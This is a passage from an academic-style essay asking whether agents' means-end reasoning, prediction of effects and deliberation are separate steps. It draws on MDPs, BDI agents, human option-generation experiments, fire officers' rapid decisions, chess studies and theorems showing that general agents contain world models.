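The argument that the three steps are separable is strongest on their concepts and premises. The evidence that a designer can improve the steps independently is mixed. In Design-World, the steps used different premises but shared one working memory, so a reminder that helped with one step could push out a fact that the agent needed for another. Experiments on language-model planners don't settle whether the steps can be improved independently either, because none removed only the module that predicts effects or only the one that evaluates them.

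The last premise shows only that separate processes are possible. Walker used IRMA partly because it allowed her to limit means-end reasoning and deliberation separately, so her results can't show that agents with other designs have separate limits.

### Every step uses knowledge of effects

An agent who wants a book uses her knowledge of the effects of actions both when she searches for ways to get it and when she compares the bookstore with the library. Treating act-effect inference as a separate step may therefore seem wrong.

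One gap in her general knowledge can damage all three steps. If she doesn't know that registering at the library will get her a library card, she won't find the option of borrowing the book. If a friend suggests registering, she will undervalue the idea, because as far as she knows it achieves nothing. If she agrees to register anyway, she won't infer that she will soon have a card, so she won't plan to borrow anything else.

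The steps therefore do have premises in common, although Walker's count leaves out general knowledge of this kind.

The objection applies to prediction, which is part of finding and weighing options, at least for an agent that searches. It doesn't apply to updating beliefs after a commitment, because that starts from an intention, which the agent doesn't have until it has finished deliberating.

An agent can also find means without knowing the effects of its actions, as the Jason agent did, if its programmer used that knowledge to write the recipes.

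### One equation for all three steps

A more serious challenge comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model that combines the three steps. An MDP describes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. A *policy* gives the agent an action for every state.

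The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines how valuable a state is to an agent that always makes the best choice from then on:

V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′/s, a) × V(s′)]

Here s is the current state, and the maximum is over the actions *a* available in it. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′/s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

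The list of available actions corresponds to the results of means-end reasoning, the probabilities to act-effect inference, and taking the maximum to deliberation.

Suppose an agent has a rug and a lamp. It has to put one in the study today and the other in the living room tomorrow. The rug is worth 56 points in the study and 70 in the living room, and the lamp is worth 30 in either. There is a 20% chance that somebody will borrow the leftover piece overnight, in which case the agent gets no points for the living room. Tomorrow's points count as much as today's, so γ is 1.

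| | Put the rug in the study | Put the lamp in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Points today | 56 | 30 |
| Piece left for the living room | Lamp, worth 30 | Rug, worth 70 |
| Expected points tomorrow | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.8 × 70 = 56 |
| **Total** | **80** | **86** |

The agent should put the lamp in the study, although the rug would earn more today. It has to work out the effects of each action before choosing, because its choice depends on what each action would leave for tomorrow.

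But the agent can still go wrong in three different ways:

- If it overlooks the lamp, it has only one option and puts the rug in the study.
- If it misremembers the rug's value in the living room as 50, it expects only 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 70 points from starting with the lamp, so it starts with the rug.
- If it fails to predict that a rug in the study will no longer be available, it expects 56 + 0.8 × 70 = 112 points from starting with the rug, and does so.

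All three mistakes lead to the same bad choice, but each is in a different part of the equation and needs a different correction. The parts can therefore differ in concept and premises, and can be improved one at a time.

Good decisions don't require separate processes. A designer who solves the decision problem in advance can give the agent a policy. The agent then looks up an action in each state, and doesn't have to find options, weigh them or predict anything while it acts. It doesn't need to store an intention either, because the policy covers every state it might end up in.

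### Translating between policies and plans

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows how to translate between such policies and the plans of a BDI agent. To turn a policy into a plan, a program starts from the agent's current state and follows the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely result. It stops when it reaches a state better than those around it. That state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan. In the furniture example, the intention is to have the lamp in the study and the rug in the living room, and the plan is to place the lamp first and then the rug.

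To turn a plan into a policy, the program assigns values that rise towards the goal, such as 1, 2 and 3, to the states along the plan, and zero to every other state. An agent that moves towards higher values will carry out the plan, but it has no guidance if it strays. The program therefore applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, which spreads the values to other states. At first, an agent that strays takes the shortest way back to its plan. As more states get values, it can find better routes.

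This translation covers only the agent's current plans. Building a policy that copied everything a BDI agent might do would require working out what the agent would intend in every state. Simari and Parsons note that this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, so they consider the full translation only of theoretical interest.

They also proved that a BDI agent's plans will follow an optimal policy if its deliberation always picks the best intention and its means-end reasoning always picks the best plan, provided that both methods break ties in the same way. The first condition is difficult to meet because, in the version of BDI they discuss, the agent deliberates about ends before it looks for means. It therefore has to pick the best end before considering what achieving it would take or how likely it is to succeed.

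Suppose an agent can get a book worth 20 points from a distant shop or one worth 15 from a shop nearby. She picks the first because it is worth more, then discovers that the trip deducts 12 points, leaving her with 8. The trip to the nearby shop would have deducted only 1, leaving her with 14. An IRMA agent that had worked out both trips before deliberating would avoid this mistake, but could still make it when choosing between ends it hadn't planned for.

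Running the steps as separate processes can therefore make decisions worse, but it means the agent doesn't have to calculate the best action for every state. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons report that MDP agents consistently outperformed BDI agents in small Tileworlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly. So whether a designer should separate the steps depends largely on the size of the problem.

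### Thomason's objection to modules

Richmond Thomason objects to separate processes as a theory of how minds work. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2011), he collects examples ranging from ordering dinner and playing table tennis to the anger of Achilles, and argues that one architecture should ideally cover them all. He accepts that people may have mental modules for perception, movement and some aspects of language. But he thinks it would be perverse to develop a theory of one type of practical reasoning, such as means-end reasoning, and then posit a module just for that type, and that the result would probably be "ad hoc and piecemeal".

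One of his examples shows why the parts are hard to isolate. A man takes a bus to visit his stockbroker for the first time and finds that the office is on the 22nd floor. He strongly dislikes elevators and isn't feeling energetic, so he reconsiders his plan. The height of the office affects how he could get there, how much he wants to go and whether he should keep his intention. Separate modules for these three questions would have to share a great deal of information.

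Yet Thomason also divides practical reasoning into six subtasks, and the agent into corresponding subsystems. He distinguishes them by what the agent concludes:

- a goal
- a plan for achieving it
- a preference
- an intention
- a decision about which plan to carry out now
- an adjustment to something already under way

The two positions are compatible if he objects only to studying one kind of reasoning by itself and then inventing a module to perform it. One could start with the whole agent and still find that it has parts. He calls his own division provisional.

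His list also suggests that three isn't the only sensible number of steps. Walker's agents know the score of every piece of furniture, but a diner torn between dessert and a diet first has to work out what she prefers. Thomason adds that an agent can't start means-end reasoning until it has narrowed down which actions and facts are relevant. A traveller planning how to reach the airport can't consider everything she could do or everything she knows. Act-effect inference isn't on his list, presumably because it ends in a belief.

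Thomason's objection is about how to build a theory, and he offers no evidence about how human minds are organised. Experiments on people can test some of the same claims.

### How options come to mind

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that an option comes to mind because it has usually been good in the past, and that people then judge it by how good it would be now. They call the remembered average of how good an option has been its *cached* value.

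A simulation shows why this could be sensible. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation takes one unit and performing one takes 25, but looking up a cached value takes no time. If the agent evaluates every action, it can act only once. If it relies on cached values alone, it can act 41 times, but often badly. When past values were an imperfect guide to present ones, agents did best by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the highest cached values.

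In the first experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind and rated each one for how much they generally liked it and how suitable it would be that night. Morris and colleagues analysed the answers of 185 people.

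| | Above the middle of the scale | Below the middle |
|---|---|---|
| General liking for foods that came to mind | 66% | 13% |
| Suitability of foods that came to mind | 49% | 33% |
| Suitability of the food they chose | 85% | 3% |

People mostly thought of foods they liked, including many that were unsuitable, and then chose a suitable one. A food's suitability had some influence on whether it came to mind, perhaps because people can search memory directly for dry or soft foods.

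Liking and suitability can be related outside the laboratory, so Morris and colleagues also used a task in which past value was irrelevant. People first learned how many points, from 1 to 12, each month was worth by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, knowing that the earlier points didn't matter for this task.

Even so, months that had been worth more were more likely to come to mind. In the first version (324 people analysed), the odds of a month coming to mind rose by about 3% for each point of its earlier value. The effect was small but appeared again in two further versions. The very worst months also came to mind more often than their value would predict, so high value wasn't the only influence. Once people had thought of a month, its earlier value had no detectable effect on whether they chose it, but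 its third letter had a strong effect.

In another experiment, people had to name the meal they would least like someone to cook for them, and foods they liked still came to mind. A liked food was more than six times as likely to come to mind in this task as a disliked food was when people named the best meal. This comparison could be misleading if people know more foods they like than dislike. A similar experiment with months avoided this problem and found a smaller effect, but it was significant in only one of two rounds of data collection.

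These results, from nine experiments with 3,972 people, are good evidence that finding options and choosing between them rely on different information. The months task also supports the claim that the steps can vary independently, because training changed which options people thought of without detectably changing how they chose between them. But the results don't fit Walker's division of premises exactly, because an agent in her task uses an item's value only when it deliberates, while people seem to use value in both steps. They seem to use a memory of how good something usually is to find options, and a judgement of how good it would be now to choose between them.

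The experiments provide much less support for separate processes. People reported their options afterwards and may have forgotten some. Morris and colleagues treat generation and choice as separable steps "for convenience", but they expect people often think of a few options, evaluate them, and then decide whether to look for more.

### Experts who consider one option

Experienced people often don't compare options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted in more than one way. At 127 of these, the officer recognised the situation as typical and knew what to do without considering an alternative. The researchers classified only 18 decisions as deliberate comparisons, though their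 discussion gives the number as 16. Most decisions took less than a minute.

An officer who had doubts about the obvious action would often imagine carrying it out. In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a highway sign, and two firefighters were holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastened from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and realised this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, then remembered the belts firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders. These fastened easily from the back, so he ordered one. He considered several options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

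The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. He had made two different mistakes, failing to think of the rope and failing to predict that the belt would be too loose.

The distinction between the steps therefore helps explain what went wrong, even though the commander didn't carry them out in order. In the more routine decisions, recognising the situation gave the officer an option and settled the choice at once. These officers rarely deliberated, if deliberation has to involve weighing options against one another. But if it includes deciding whether a single option is good enough, the commander at the highway sign deliberated several times, each time by predicting what would happen.

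Klein and colleagues' figures may be unreliable. The officers were describing events from memory, and they may have compared options without being aware of it. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that made something count as a decision point. The study also had no formal measure of whether different researchers would classify the decisions the same way.

Research on chess suggests that considering one option works best for experts. In an earlier experiment with 34 players, including grandmasters, people often preferred the first move they thought of, and the moves they thought of later were worse. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them less skilled. The lower-rated players' first moves weren't clearly better than their later ones. Good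 moves may come to mind first for grandmasters, so they have less need to deliberate. Weaker players have more need to compare options, but doing so may not help much, since Raab and colleagues found that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

### What a capable agent must be able to predict

Some designers give an agent a separate model for predicting what its actions will do. Brooks thought that robots could manage without one by responding directly to the world. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. An observer can recover those predictions from the agent's behaviour.

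In the rug and lamp example, putting the lamp in the study is the better choice only if there is more than a 65% chance that nobody will borrow the leftover piece. If a capable agent starts with the lamp, an observer who knows the points can infer that the chance is above 65%. The observer can narrow the range further by changing the task.

Richens and colleagues do this with pairs of goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

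- press the left button, then push the door until it has made ten attempts, with the door opening at most *k* times
- press the right button, then make ten attempts, with the door opening more than *k* times

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the more likely result. If *k* is 6, the right button is best because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. If *k* is 7, the left button is best because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. An observer who sees the agent switch buttons when *k* goes from 6 to 7 can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent.

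The proof makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent can observe the complete state of the world and has at least two actions.
- It always does the same thing when it has the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

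The proof actually needs the last condition only for a small set of goals. If the true probability of some result is P, the observer's estimate will be wrong by no more than

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals and always has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. If the true probability is 70%, the estimate will be within about 7 percentage points. This margin of error shrinks as the agent becomes more successful or can handle longer goals.

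Richens and colleagues also proved that an observer can't recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even if the agent always acts optimally. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, they tested agents that violated the last assumption by failing completely at some longer goals. The recovered predictions were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

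*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random. Agents that choose partly at random still need to learn about the world, but the estimates recovered from them are less accurate. The proof for these agents also requires δ to be less than one half.

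These theorems are good evidence that a capable agent needs to know what its actions do, but they don't show that it makes predictions in a separate step. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In the same sense, a finished policy for the furniture task contains information about the chance of borrowing, although an agent following it never calculates that chance. The term "world model" can hide this difference. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for many things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video.

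The theorems also concern general knowledge of actions, which isn't enough to prevent the mistake that Walker studied. An agent could know exactly what happens when it moves a rug and still forget that it has already planned to use the rug in another room. If it forgot such things often, it would fail at too many multi-step goals to meet the theorems' assumptions.
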